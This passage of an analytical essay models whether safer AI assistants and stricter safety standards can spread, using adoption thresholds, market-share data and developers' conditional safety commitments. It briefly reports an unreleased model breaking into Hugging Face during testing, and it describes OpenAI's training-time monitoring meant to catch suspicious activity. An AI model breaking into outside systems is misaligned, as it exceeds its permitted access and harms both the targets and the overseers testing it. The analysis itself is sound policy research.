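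If people try the rival at a steady rate whatever its share, its success depends on whether they keep it. Suppose that each month 5% of those who use only the incumbent add the rival, and 20% of those with both drop it. The share with both levels off at 20% of the population, because 4% of the population then adds the rival each month and 4% drops it. Counting each person with both as half a supporter gives the rival 10% support, which is below a retention threshold of 15%. If only 10% of those with both dropped the rival each month, their share would rise toward 33%. Once it passed 30%, the rival's support would pass 15%, people would stop dropping it, and everyone would eventually have both. Tamm and colleagues regard that outcome as artificial for languages, because people would have to keep learning a language that nobody speaks exclusively, but it is quite ordinary for software.

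The weak point in this application is the retention threshold. An assistant, unlike a language, is useful even if nobody else uses it, so people are more likely to drop a second one because they use it too little to justify the subscription than because few others use it. That threshold depends on their own use, not on market share. Without a threshold based on market share, the rival levels off at 20% or 33% in these examples, and neither system displaces the other. Such a threshold could still exist within a company, where the IT department might stop supporting a system that only a few employees use.

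### How many people and firms use several systems

Measurements of how often users keep both systems vary widely, mostly because they count different things. In *AI Premium*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) analysed accounts on the marketplace OpenRouter from January 2024 to April 2026 and found that 60% had used at least two models and 30% at least five. Those figures include people who replaced one model with another, and even people who moved to a newer version of the same model, because the study counts each version as a separate model. Use on the same day is a better measure of keeping both, and accounts used two or more models on 32% of their active days.

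Most of these accounts still rely mainly on one model. The average account sent 79% of its tokens to its most-used model, and half of accounts sent at least 93%. The study also reports that 70% of accounts used at least two providers. This is higher than the figure for models, presumably because several companies may host the same model, so an account that uses two providers isn't necessarily using two models.

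*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to study firms' use of AI models. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of the firms using several models put over 90% of their use through one of them, although a substantial share gave a second model at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms are mostly experimenting. The records are a poor guide to how often firms keep an incumbent and a rival side by side. The only widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so many firms with several models were probably combining two products of one company. The records also omit whatever firms bought elsewhere.

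Surveys of very large companies give much higher numbers. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) covers 100 executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. In January 2026, 81% said they were using three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. This includes models they were only testing. Anthropic's models, for example, were in production at 44% of the companies and in production or testing at 63%. The investment firm behind the survey owns a stake in OpenAI, and it did not choose the executives at random. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), which gathers industry surveys, reports that 37% of enterprises had five or more models in production in 2025, up from 29% the year before.

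### Why a firm and an application differ

A large firm has many uses for AI and can settle on a different model for each. Suppose a firm runs ten applications, each built on a single model, and each has an 80% chance of using the incumbent and a 20% chance of using the rival. The chance that the firm uses both is 89%, even though no single application uses both. Wang and colleagues found this kind of split, with OpenAI leading in general chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic in software development and data analysis.

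A single application has more reason to stay with one model, because each additional model needs its own instructions and tests. How much this matters depends on the buyer. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) note in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that an OpenRouter customer changes models by editing one string of text, but they expect companies whose systems have passed formal checks to switch more slowly.

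Fradkin looked at four popular applications on OpenRouter in early 2025, two for programming and two for chatting with characters, and all four used several models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular in both programming tools, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. But programmers choose the model themselves in these tools, so a tool's mix of models could come from many people who each use only one.

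The two-option model therefore suits a single application better than a whole firm. A threshold could keep a safer AI system out of many applications even if most large firms reported in surveys that they used it somewhere.

### What a safer second system changes

With the same number of users, the rival can prevent more or less harm depending on which tasks they give it. In the outcome where 55% of people use both systems, suppose that 80% of all harm comes from risky tasks, such as letting an agent act on someone's email and files, and that the rival does half as much harm as the incumbent on any task. Total harm falls by about 3% if users of both give the rival half of their low-risk tasks and none of the risky ones, but by 22% if they give it all of their risky tasks and nothing else.

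Some evidence suggests a figure closer to 3%. All ten participants in *One Is Not Enough* had a primary model for their frequent, core tasks and used others for checking, polishing or special needs. The study included only people who already used at least two systems, so it cannot show how common this is. Wang and colleagues found that 65% of the companies they surveyed preferred AI products from established suppliers when these were available, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. Trust and integration matter most for an agent with access to email and files, so users may move the riskiest work last.

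Yet people do sort tasks by how much a failure would hurt them. One participant in the diary study used a fast, cheap model for questions about pharmacies or car maintenance but insisted on the most capable one for work, because correcting errors took too much time. Such a user could move important tasks to a system that made fewer dangerous mistakes, provided that they could notice the difference and would be the one harmed by the mistakes.

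A second system can also reduce harm by checking the first. Four of the ten participants pasted one model's answer into another to verify it, and one sent the evidence back to the original model to check again. If the 55% checked answers this way on every risky task, and the rival caught a third of the dangerous mistakes, harm from mistakes on those tasks would fall by about 18% without anyone leaving the incumbent. Checking doesn't protect privacy, because the incumbent has already received the user's data, and pasting its answer into the rival may give a second company a copy.

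## What shifts in AI market shares show

If AI assistants had a sharp adoption threshold of 20%, a rival with 5% of users could not grow. Several assistants have been in that position since 2023, when OpenAI's ChatGPT dominated the market. Their history is a test of the threshold even if none is safer than ChatGPT, because the test requires only a large incumbent and a small rival.

### Small rivals that grew

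The longest series comes from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses Similarweb's data to compare visits to the seven largest chatbot websites, six of which appear here.

| Assistant | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 56.6% |
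| Google's Gemini | 5.6% | 14.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% | 27.3% | 24.7% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| xAI's Grok | 1.0% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Perplexity | 2.2% | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

In October 2025, Claude, Grok and Perplexity had nearly equal shares. A year later, Claude's share had grown fivefold, while the other two had shrunk. With a sharp adoption threshold of 20%, the model predicts the two declines but rules out Claude's rise, no matter how much people preferred Claude.

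A spread of thresholds allows some growth. With an average threshold of 20% and a width w of 0.07, a rival at 2.3% grows if its relative pull is above about 0.89, or nearly eight times the incumbent's. But it grows slowly, because few people have thresholds that low. Claude's share rose from 2.3% to 8.2% in three months. With these thresholds, that rise would take about ten months, even if nobody left Claude and willing users took only six weeks on average to switch. With w = 0.10 it would take about 14 weeks, which is close to the actual time, but again only if nobody left. Growth is easier in the original model, where a rival at 2.3% can grow if its pull is above 0.76, given an exponent of 1.31.

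### Why the estimates disagree

Market share can be measured by users or sessions as well as by web visits. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports figures from Sensor Tower, an analytics company that counts the people who use each assistant on the web or in an app. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate of sessions, so someone who opens an assistant ten times is counted ten times.

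Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated how much businesses spend on AI models in an annual survey published by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Wang and colleagues also asked very large companies about spending in a survey published by the investment firm a16z.

| What the estimate counts | Date | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who use each assistant | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
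| Visits to chatbot websites | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Web and app sessions | September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Businesses' spending on models | 2025 | 27% | 21% | 40% |
| Very large companies' spending | January 2026 | About 56% | Not given | Not given |

Part of the gap between 46% and 81% comes from how much each person uses an assistant. According to *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a summary of Sensor Tower's findings, people spend about 215 minutes a month with ChatGPT, 120 with Claude and 100 with Gemini. Multiplying these times by each assistant's number of users gives ChatGPT 71% of the total time people spend with the three. The 81% is less certain than the other figures. Search Engine Land notes that Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the research company SparkToro, disputed the method of an earlier Graphite report on AI use.

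ChatGPT's share of sessions may have fallen only slightly. But a threshold that comes from meeting a system's users depends on how many people use that system, and ChatGPT's share of users fell below half in March 2026.

Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of enterprise use fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Menlo invests in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, and each firm's figures are more favorable to the company it backs. Differences in method also help explain the gap. Menlo included startups and estimated spending from companies' use of models in their own software, which leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions. Wang and colleagues at a16z excluded coding startups, which probably buy heavily from Anthropic, since Menlo estimates that Anthropic has 54% of the coding market.

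Startups alone can't explain the gap between the two surveys. If large companies give OpenAI 56% of their spending, they could make up at most 48% of the market Menlo describes, even if startups bought nothing from OpenAI. Either the surveys also differ in what they count as spending, or one of them is far off. But Wang and colleagues, like Menlo, found Anthropic and Google gaining at OpenAI's expense.

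More recent figures come from Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards and can see which AI companies its American customers pay. *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that 19.5% of them paid Anthropic in January 2026, up from 4% a year earlier. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, and by August it led by 43.8% to 39.8%, according to *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). These are percentages of all businesses on Ramp, many of which pay both companies.

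Ramp's customers adopt AI earlier than most businesses. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) found that 50.4% of them paid for AI in March, while a US government estimate for businesses in general was 18.9%. Ramp's data are therefore a poor guide to the size of the market, but they still show that a rival that began with 4% of these customers reached more than ten times that share in under two years.

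### Few firms change provider

Other figures suggest that customers seldom switch vendors. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at startups and large companies. Over the previous year, 11% had switched vendors, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor, and 23% had changed nothing. Wang and colleagues found that many large companies still used OpenAI's older models, often because they had adopted them early and the models worked well enough.

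At that pace, switching alone could not have produced the shift that Menlo reports, unless the firms that switched were unusually large. If every switch had been to Anthropic, two years at 11% would have added 22 percentage points to its share, but it gained 28 between 2023 and 2025. The rest probably came from new customers and new projects. For example, a company can leave its old customer-service system on an OpenAI model and build its next product on Claude.

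Ramp's customers cancel more often. About 4% of businesses cancel with each company every month, which compounds to 39% a year. A business that cancels doesn't necessarily change provider, and a small firm can end a subscription more easily than a large one can rebuild its software.

Ramp found that OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers at nearly the same rate. The threshold model predicts that if Anthropic were below its threshold and OpenAI above, Anthropic would lose customers at a higher rate, because its customers would leave for OpenAI while OpenAI's stayed.

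In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) used records of more than 100 trillion tokens from the marketplace OpenRouter to compare groups of users by when they started using an AI model. For some models, some early groups kept using the model far longer than later groups did. Under the Abrams-Strogatz model, early users of a small system should instead be the most likely to leave, because they have the fewest other users around them. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the longer use to a good match between the AI model and a need those users already had.

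In the same records, Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, grew from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter's staff and a16z wrote the study together, and both have an interest in a lively market, but that growth is hard to reconcile with an adoption threshold of even 5%.

The slowness of firms to change provider therefore looks more like habit or switching costs than a threshold.

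### Did new users do it?

The threshold model assumes a constant population, but the number of people using AI has grown fast. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD's AI team, estimates that users of the three main chatbots' websites rose from 18% of the population to 28% in the year to January 2026, on average across 37 countries. That is 56 newcomers for every 100 users at the start of the year. If a rival had 5 of those 100 users and attracted 30% of the newcomers, it would end the year with about 22 users out of 156, or 14%, without persuading anyone to switch.

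The web figures fit this well. Between October 2025 and October 2026, ChatGPT's share of visits fell by more than 16 percentage points, but its monthly visits fell by only 2%. Gemini gained about 1.5 billion visits a month and Claude about 1 billion. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports, from Similarweb's data, that ChatGPT grew by 87% in a year among American app users and Claude by 349%.

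Under this defence, the equation still describes existing users. But if people need to meet enough users of a system before they adopt it, or prefer the larger network, that should apply to newcomers as well. If newcomers ignore a rival's small share and only existing users hesitate, the likelier explanation is a switching cost, which doesn't need a threshold.

When Anthropic was smallest, it grew mainly by attracting businesses that already had a competing system, which an adoption threshold is supposed to prevent. *The Great AI Switching*, a dashboard built from Ramp's data, follows businesses from March 2024 to February 2026. At the start, 78% of Anthropic's customers had used another AI provider first. That share later fell to 34%, as the proportion of first-time buyers choosing Anthropic rose from 13% to 65%.

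Many of these customers added Anthropic without dropping OpenAI. In January 2026, 79% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also paid OpenAI, and Ramp concluded that adding explained Anthropic's growth better than replacement did. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers "switched" from another vendor, but given the overlap, some of them probably kept both. This makes little difference to the three-group model, because its take-up threshold also stops people from adding a rival that few others use.

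Shares also changed while total visits were roughly flat. From March to September 2026, combined visits to the seven websites stayed between 9.8 and 10.4 billion a month. Claude's visits rose from 614 million in March to at least 947 million in May, raising its share from about 6% to about 9%. Some of those visits could still have come from new users, since total visits can stay flat while people arrive and leave.

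Future data should separate the two explanations better, because growth among businesses is slowing. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October. With fewer newcomers, more of a small rival's growth will have to come from the incumbent's users.

### A large share among programmers

The model also assumes that people mix evenly, so everyone sees the same shares. Claude users don't seem to be spread evenly through the population. The OECD found that the websites most strongly associated with Claude's audience in 2025 included LinkedIn and two sites programmers use, GitHub and Stack Overflow. For ChatGPT, they included YouTube and Instagram.

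A rival could therefore reach its threshold within one group of users even if its share of the whole market is far lower. Suppose that programmers are a tenth of all users and talk about AI only with one another. If the rival has 2% of the whole market, all of them programmers, then 20% of programmers use it, which is enough to reach a threshold of 20%. But if half of a programmer's contacts work in other fields, only 10% of those contacts use the rival, which is below the threshold.

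Anthropic's growth looks like this in some ways. Menlo estimated Anthropic's share of the coding market at 42% in mid-2025 and 54% by the end of that year, and OpenAI's at 21% both times. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* describes Anthropic as popular first with engineers and enthusiasts, then with a wider public. By February 2026, Anthropic was winning about 70% of first-time business buyers who chose between it and OpenAI.

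Dividing the market by country doesn't reconcile the threshold with the data, because Claude's share of web visits was below 20% in every country measured. In September 2026, it ranged from 1.3% in China to 15.5% in Australia across 18 countries, and in October it was 14.8% in the United States. For the threshold to hold, the relevant group would have to be an occupation or something narrower, such as one company's engineers.

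Tully and colleagues attribute Claude's first users among programmers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and to tools such as Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies. When a new model came out, a Cursor user could select it from a menu the same day, without knowing anyone who had tried it. A strict threshold rules out this kind of adoption, whatever the size of the group.

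A defender of the model could also choose the group after seeing the result. Any growing system will have a large share of some group, so the defender could always find one in which it had passed the threshold. To test the model fairly, researchers would have to name the group and its threshold beforehand, then check whether systems below that threshold fail in that group. I know of no such test using AI data.

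### Assistants that come with the phone

Gemini's growth is easier to reconcile with a threshold, because Google can put Gemini in front of people who never chose it. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that Gemini's share of daily users among the top seven chatbot apps rose from 9% to 25% worldwide between August 2025 and February 2026, and points to Gemini's place in Android phones and Google Search. Businesses that pay for Google's Workspace software also get Gemini with it. A default setting or a bundle can raise a system's share above a 20% threshold without anyone adopting it because others use it.

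Gemini's share of web visits peaked at 28.6% in June 2026 and then fell for four months. The fall could mean that distribution had lifted its share above what its pull would support, although web visits miss much of its use on phones.

Microsoft's Copilot shows that distribution doesn't guarantee lasting use. Its American web visits roughly doubled in the spring of 2026, but about two thirds of visitors left after a single page, and visits then fell back. Momentic thinks another Microsoft product was probably sending them there. Most Copilot users use it inside Windows and Office, so its web share of 0.7% understates its reach.

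Claude had no phone system or office suite to bring it users, but a dispute about military contracts put it in the news in early March 2026. A rival still below a sharp adoption threshold should have shrunk after that or, at best, stayed level. Claude instead kept its gains through the summer, and its visits rose another 24% in October.

### Did safety move anyone?

Menlo asked companies in 2024 why they changed models. Security and safety was the most common reason, at 46%, followed by price at 44% and performance at 42% (quoted in Willison, 2024). *Changing of the guard* (heise online) reports that in the mid-2025 survey, performance came first at 61%, followed by price at 36%, and only 22% named security and compliance.

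The two answers are not the same, so the drop may not reflect a collapse of interest in safety. "Compliance" means following rules, and a company can worry about safety without having a rule to follow. The later survey was also small. If only the firms that had changed vendor answered the question, 22% would be about four of roughly 17 firms.

Both categories also mix harm to the company with harm to other people. A company that wants its customer records kept private is protecting itself, and it will pay for that. Neither survey shows whether any company switched providers to protect people outside it.

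Consumers reacted to an AI company's conduct in 2026. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon after Anthropic had declined a partnership with it. According to Huang, US uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked at about 200% above their average in the week of March 9 to 15, and many of those users appeared to switch to Claude. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5, and its web visits more than doubled between February and March.

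The dispute can't account for all of Claude's growth. Anthropic was already gaining among businesses in January, when its share on Ramp rose from 16.7% to 19.5%. Ramp suggests that choosing Claude had become partly a matter of identity, since OpenAI's rival coding product was cheaper and about as good. In March, people learned whom each company would work with. Such conduct is easy to observe because a headline can report it, but it is weak evidence of how often a company's assistant leaks data or makes a dangerous mistake.

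Protective rules can also make a system less attractive. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, quotes Kharazian's view that Anthropic's model Fable 5 disappointed partly because of its price and partly because of data-storage requirements that regulators had imposed. Anthropic had told users it must keep their data for 30 days. If this storage is meant to catch misuse, it benefits the public but reduces the customer's privacy, and some customers will go elsewhere.

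### Why a safer system may have no extra pull

Users notice within minutes whether an assistant is fast or writes good code, but dangerous mistakes are too rare for most people to compare. Suppose the incumbent makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000 tasks and the safer rival in one of every 20,000 (both rates are invented). Someone who gives an assistant 1,000 tasks a year has about a 90% chance of seeing no such mistake from the incumbent and a 95% chance of seeing none from the rival. After a year with each, most people would have no reason to think one was safer than the other.

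Users also bear only part of the harm. If each mistake does $1,000 of damage, the rival prevents $50 of damage per user each year. If a fifth of that damage would fall on the user, switching is worth $10 a year to them, but they will value it at only $5 if they underestimate the rival's safety advantage by half. If the rival is also slower, and the delay costs the user $10 a year, switching will seem to the user like a $5 loss, even though it would leave people as a whole $40 better off.

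This rival's relative pull is below 0.5, so it could not overtake the incumbent from a small start even without a threshold. Claude's rise shows that a small system can take users from a large one when people can see what they gain. A system whose main advantage is safety has to make that advantage visible or give users another reason to choose the system.

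## Safety standards among developers

A safety standard may work less well when few developers have adopted it, whereas an AI assistant works just as well for its user when few other people have chosen it. A developer that adopts a strict standard can lose business to competitors that don't, and some safeguards do little for the public unless every developer has them. Several developers have written policies with conditions that depend on what other developers do. An adoption threshold is therefore more likely for safety standards than for AI assistants.

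### What developers can adopt

Many large developers publish their own safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards the developers will apply once a model has those capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

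Other standards come from outside the companies. Developers can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI, and auditors certify those that meet it. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, offers guidance but no certification. The newest is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

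| Standard | What adopters do | Adopters | Stricter alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own framework | Set their own danger levels and safeguards | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia and four others | The safeguards Anthropic recommends for the whole industry |
| EU code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report to the EU's AI Office | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and smaller firms; xAI for the safety chapter only | A rule that an outside body must accept the safety case |
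| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run a management system that auditors inspect | Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, for at least some AI services | Independent tests of the models themselves |
| NIST framework | Follow voluntary guidance | No register; OpenAI names it as an influence | ISO/IEC 42001, because auditors check it |
| Paris Call | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven others, but not Google or Meta | The EU code, which has a law behind it |

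The signatures for the EU code date from August 2025. Meta refused to sign.

These standards seldom compete directly, because a developer can adopt several. Anthropic has adopted at least four of the five. OpenAI has two frameworks of its own. It designed the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of Californian and European law, and it keeps an older framework for practices that go beyond the law. The shares of developers that have adopted each standard therefore don't add up to 100%.

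Among AI developers, the incumbent standard is the set of safeguards that most large developers have now, and the safer rival is a stricter set. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows both, with the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the industry in the next. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends security roughly at level 4 of a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. That level should stop routine operations by the most capable state hackers. For itself, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security but not level 4.

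Google has raised its security for three types of dangerous capability to "level 2+", on a scale that roughly follows RAND's (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). This level and the stricter standard's level apply to different capabilities, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the gap between current practice and that standard.

### Thresholds in company policies

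Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic then dropped a pledge to pause development if capabilities advanced faster than safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards, though GovAI's first reaction to the change was rather negative.

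The current policy, in force since July, contains three commitments that depend on competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the older of its two frameworks, has a clause that works in the opposite direction. The table shows how many of a developer's nine competitors would trigger each clause if there were ten large developers.

| Developer | Trigger | Competitors needed | What the developer does |
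|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | One | May lower its own safeguards, within limits |
| Anthropic | Every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk | All that have or will soon have such a model | Matches or exceeds their protection, delaying its own models if necessary |
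| Anthropic | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | One | Makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
| Anthropic | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | None | Makes the strong safety case alone, for as long as it keeps its lead |

Anthropic's promise to match its competitors once all of them can make a strong safety case sets the adoption threshold, x*, as high as possible. OpenAI's clause resembles the incumbent's threshold, y*, because it concerns when an adopter may go back, and a single competitor is enough to allow that. If all ten developers followed both rules and eight had adopted a strict standard, neither of the other two would join them, and all eight could relax. With nine adopters, the outcome would depend on whether the last developer joined before the others gave up, so the standard would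 be secure only once all ten had adopted it.

Both companies' rules are less fragile than that. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic reserves the right to be more cautious than its clauses require. Its promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguard could help that safeguard spread from a single adopter, if the safeguard is easy to copy.

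Google DeepMind makes a weaker statement in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that its safeguards would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection." This describes how effective the safeguards are and doesn't permit the company to drop them. But a developer that adopts a safeguard only for the public's sake has little reason to pay for it if it does no good, so for that developer the statement comes close to permission to drop the safeguard.

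Developers also revise these texts often. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the existing framework in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks.

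Developers' actions in 2026 suggest that they wait for one another less than their policies allow. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during testing. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay that announced the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also proposed principles for legislation that would cover Anthropic's competitors. A pause is temporary, however, and a developer willing to pause alone might not pay for level 4 security year after year.

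### Why a developer watches its competitors

Some safeguards slow down the company that uses them. OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token during the training of its most capable models and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Constantin estimates that this takes about 20% more computing. With a fixed number of chips, a developer would have about a sixth less computing for the training itself. If every developer did the same, the monitoring would slow them all down without putting any of them behind the others.

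That can produce a threshold of the kind derived earlier from users' costs. Suppose a safeguard saves a developer $30 million a year by preventing accidents and reassuring customers, but would cost it $100 million a year in lost business if none of its nine competitors had adopted it, and proportionally less as more of them did (both figures are invented). If six competitors have adopted it, the developer would lose $33 million to the other three, so it stays out. If seven have, it would lose only $22 million, so it joins. If the safeguard saved more than $100 million, the developer would adopt it even if no competitor had. OpenAI seems to have been in that position after the break-in, since it made the monitoring mandatory without waiting for anyone.

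The cost per developer of checking compliance with a standard can also fall as more developers adopt it. If auditors need $10 million to develop their methods and $1 million for each inspection, a lone adopter pays $11 million, while ten adopters pay $2 million each. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template that any developer may copy. It draws mainly on the EU code, so a developer that adopts the code now can reuse existing work.

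Legal recognition of a safety standard depends much less on how many developers have adopted it. OpenAI can use one document to satisfy rules in California and the EU, which saves it work whether or not its competitors do the same. A regulator can also recognise a standard that nobody has adopted yet.

How much the public benefits when only some developers adopt a safeguard depends on the type of harm. If nine of ten developers with equally capable models block requests for help with a biological weapon, an attacker can go to the tenth, so the safeguard does little until everyone has it. With accidents, every adoption helps. If each of the ten developers' models cause the same amount of accidental harm and a safeguard halves it, each adopter reduces the original total by 5%. Google DeepMind's sentence about all relevant organisations therefore fits misuse and model theft much better than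 accidents.

A chatbot user rarely faces any of this. Someone who switches to an assistant that leaks less data benefits immediately and loses nothing to people who stay with the old one.

### Ten developers are not a population

The equation describes smooth flows between large groups. With ten developers, the share of adopters moves in steps of 10 percentage points, so thresholds of 21% and 29% are equivalent because both require three adopters. A spread of thresholds also means little with so few developers. If 10% of them have low thresholds, that is one company, and the outcome depends on which one.

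Chance also matters far more. Suppose three of ten developers have adopted the stricter standard, both thresholds are 25%, and the stricter standard's relative pull is 0.6. The equation predicts coexistence, with the stricter standard at 60%, or six developers. But if each developer switches at random times, at the average rates in the equation, the number of adopters fluctuates randomly. If it falls to two, the stricter standard is below its threshold and dies out, and if it reaches eight, the same happens to the old standard. Starting from three, the stricter standard ends up with all ten developers 58% of the time and with none 42% of the time. Coexistence would last forever in a large population, but here the number of adopters reaches two or eight after about five years on average, using the earlier two-year time unit for developers who take four years to switch.

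Developers also switch strategically rather than at random. A programmer choosing a coding model is too small to affect its market share, but a large developer knows that its own decision moves the share by ten percentage points. If two developers have adopted a standard and the threshold is three, a third can start the takeover by joining. It might join for that reason, or wait for another company to go first. The equation doesn't represent either strategy, because everyone in it responds only to the current share.

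Conditional promises can also take a standard from no adopters to ten in a day, which the equation rules out. This can happen if ten developers each promise to adopt the standard once the other nine make the same promise. One refusal would prevent this, and Meta's refusal to sign the EU code suggests that unanimity is hard to get. Each developer also needs to know whether the others are keeping their word. Anthropic requires "strong evidence" of competitors' safety measures and admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether its conditions apply.

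A law can make all ten developers adopt a standard at once, regardless of how many already had. In the model, this is an outside flow. Standards may usually be adopted this way. OpenAI wrote its second framework because California and the EU required something like it, and Anthropic thinks outside bodies with authority over all frontier developers would probably be the best way to put its industry recommendations into practice.

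The threshold idea therefore suits developers better than chatbot users, because developers do have reasons to wait for one another. The Abrams-Strogatz equation suits developers less well than chatbot users, because a model of ten companies should list each company by name, with what it gains and what it knows about the others.

### Adopting a standard in name

This analysis assumes that developers who adopt a standard follow it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines proxy compliance, in which a company meets a standard's visible requirements but does little about the harm the standard is meant to prevent.

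In one model, a vendor sells an AI system to another company, the deployer. The vendor chooses how easy the system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. The deployer then decides how closely to monitor the system. If harm occurs and either company has produced usable evidence, a regulator can penalise the vendor. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the deployer can act on what it finds, such as by leaving or demanding compensation, and switching costs weaken the threat to do either. A locked-in deployer therefore monitors less, so the regulator gets less evidence and the vendor has less reason to prevent harm.

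Greater openness to audits costs the vendor money and exposes it to more penalties, so it stops at the minimum that customers require. In the worked example, harm has a 60% chance of occurring if the vendor does nothing. The vendor lowers that chance by e, the deployer monitors with intensity m, s is the switching cost, and Δ is the extra exposure from independent audits:

m = [(0.6 − e)/(1 + s)]·e^(−0.2 − m)

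e = 1 − e^(−0.2 − m)/(1 + m) + Δ

The variable e cannot exceed 0.6, because at that value no harm is left to prevent. (In the powers, e is instead the mathematical constant, about 2.718.)

| Switching cost (s) | Independent audits (Δ) | Reduction in the chance of harm | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 23 points | 37% |
| 1 | 0 | 33 points | 27% |
| 0 | 0 | 39 points | 21% |
| 1 | 1 | 60 points | 0% |

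Burnat and Davidson give the first, second and fourth rows. The third follows from their equations and supports their view that lock-in makes proxy compliance worse but isn't necessary for it. In the last row, which they present as a combined reform, the audits alone remove all of the harm. Any Δ above about 0.42 is enough in this example, even with a switching cost of 9.

The model has a single vendor and does not include market share. A stricter standard can therefore fail to reduce harm even without an adoption threshold and even if every developer has signed it. Counting how many developers have adopted the standard would not reveal this failure.

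The result depends on strong assumptions. The vendor has no reputation to protect and loses from harm only through penalties. The deployer can see how much the vendor has done to prevent harm, but buys whenever the system meets the minimum for audits. Even if the model included a safer vendor, that vendor therefore couldn't win customers by being safer. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that the model leaves out repeated dealings and competition between vendors, and that its numbers are illustrative. The model shows how proxy compliance could arise, but doesn't estimate how common it is.

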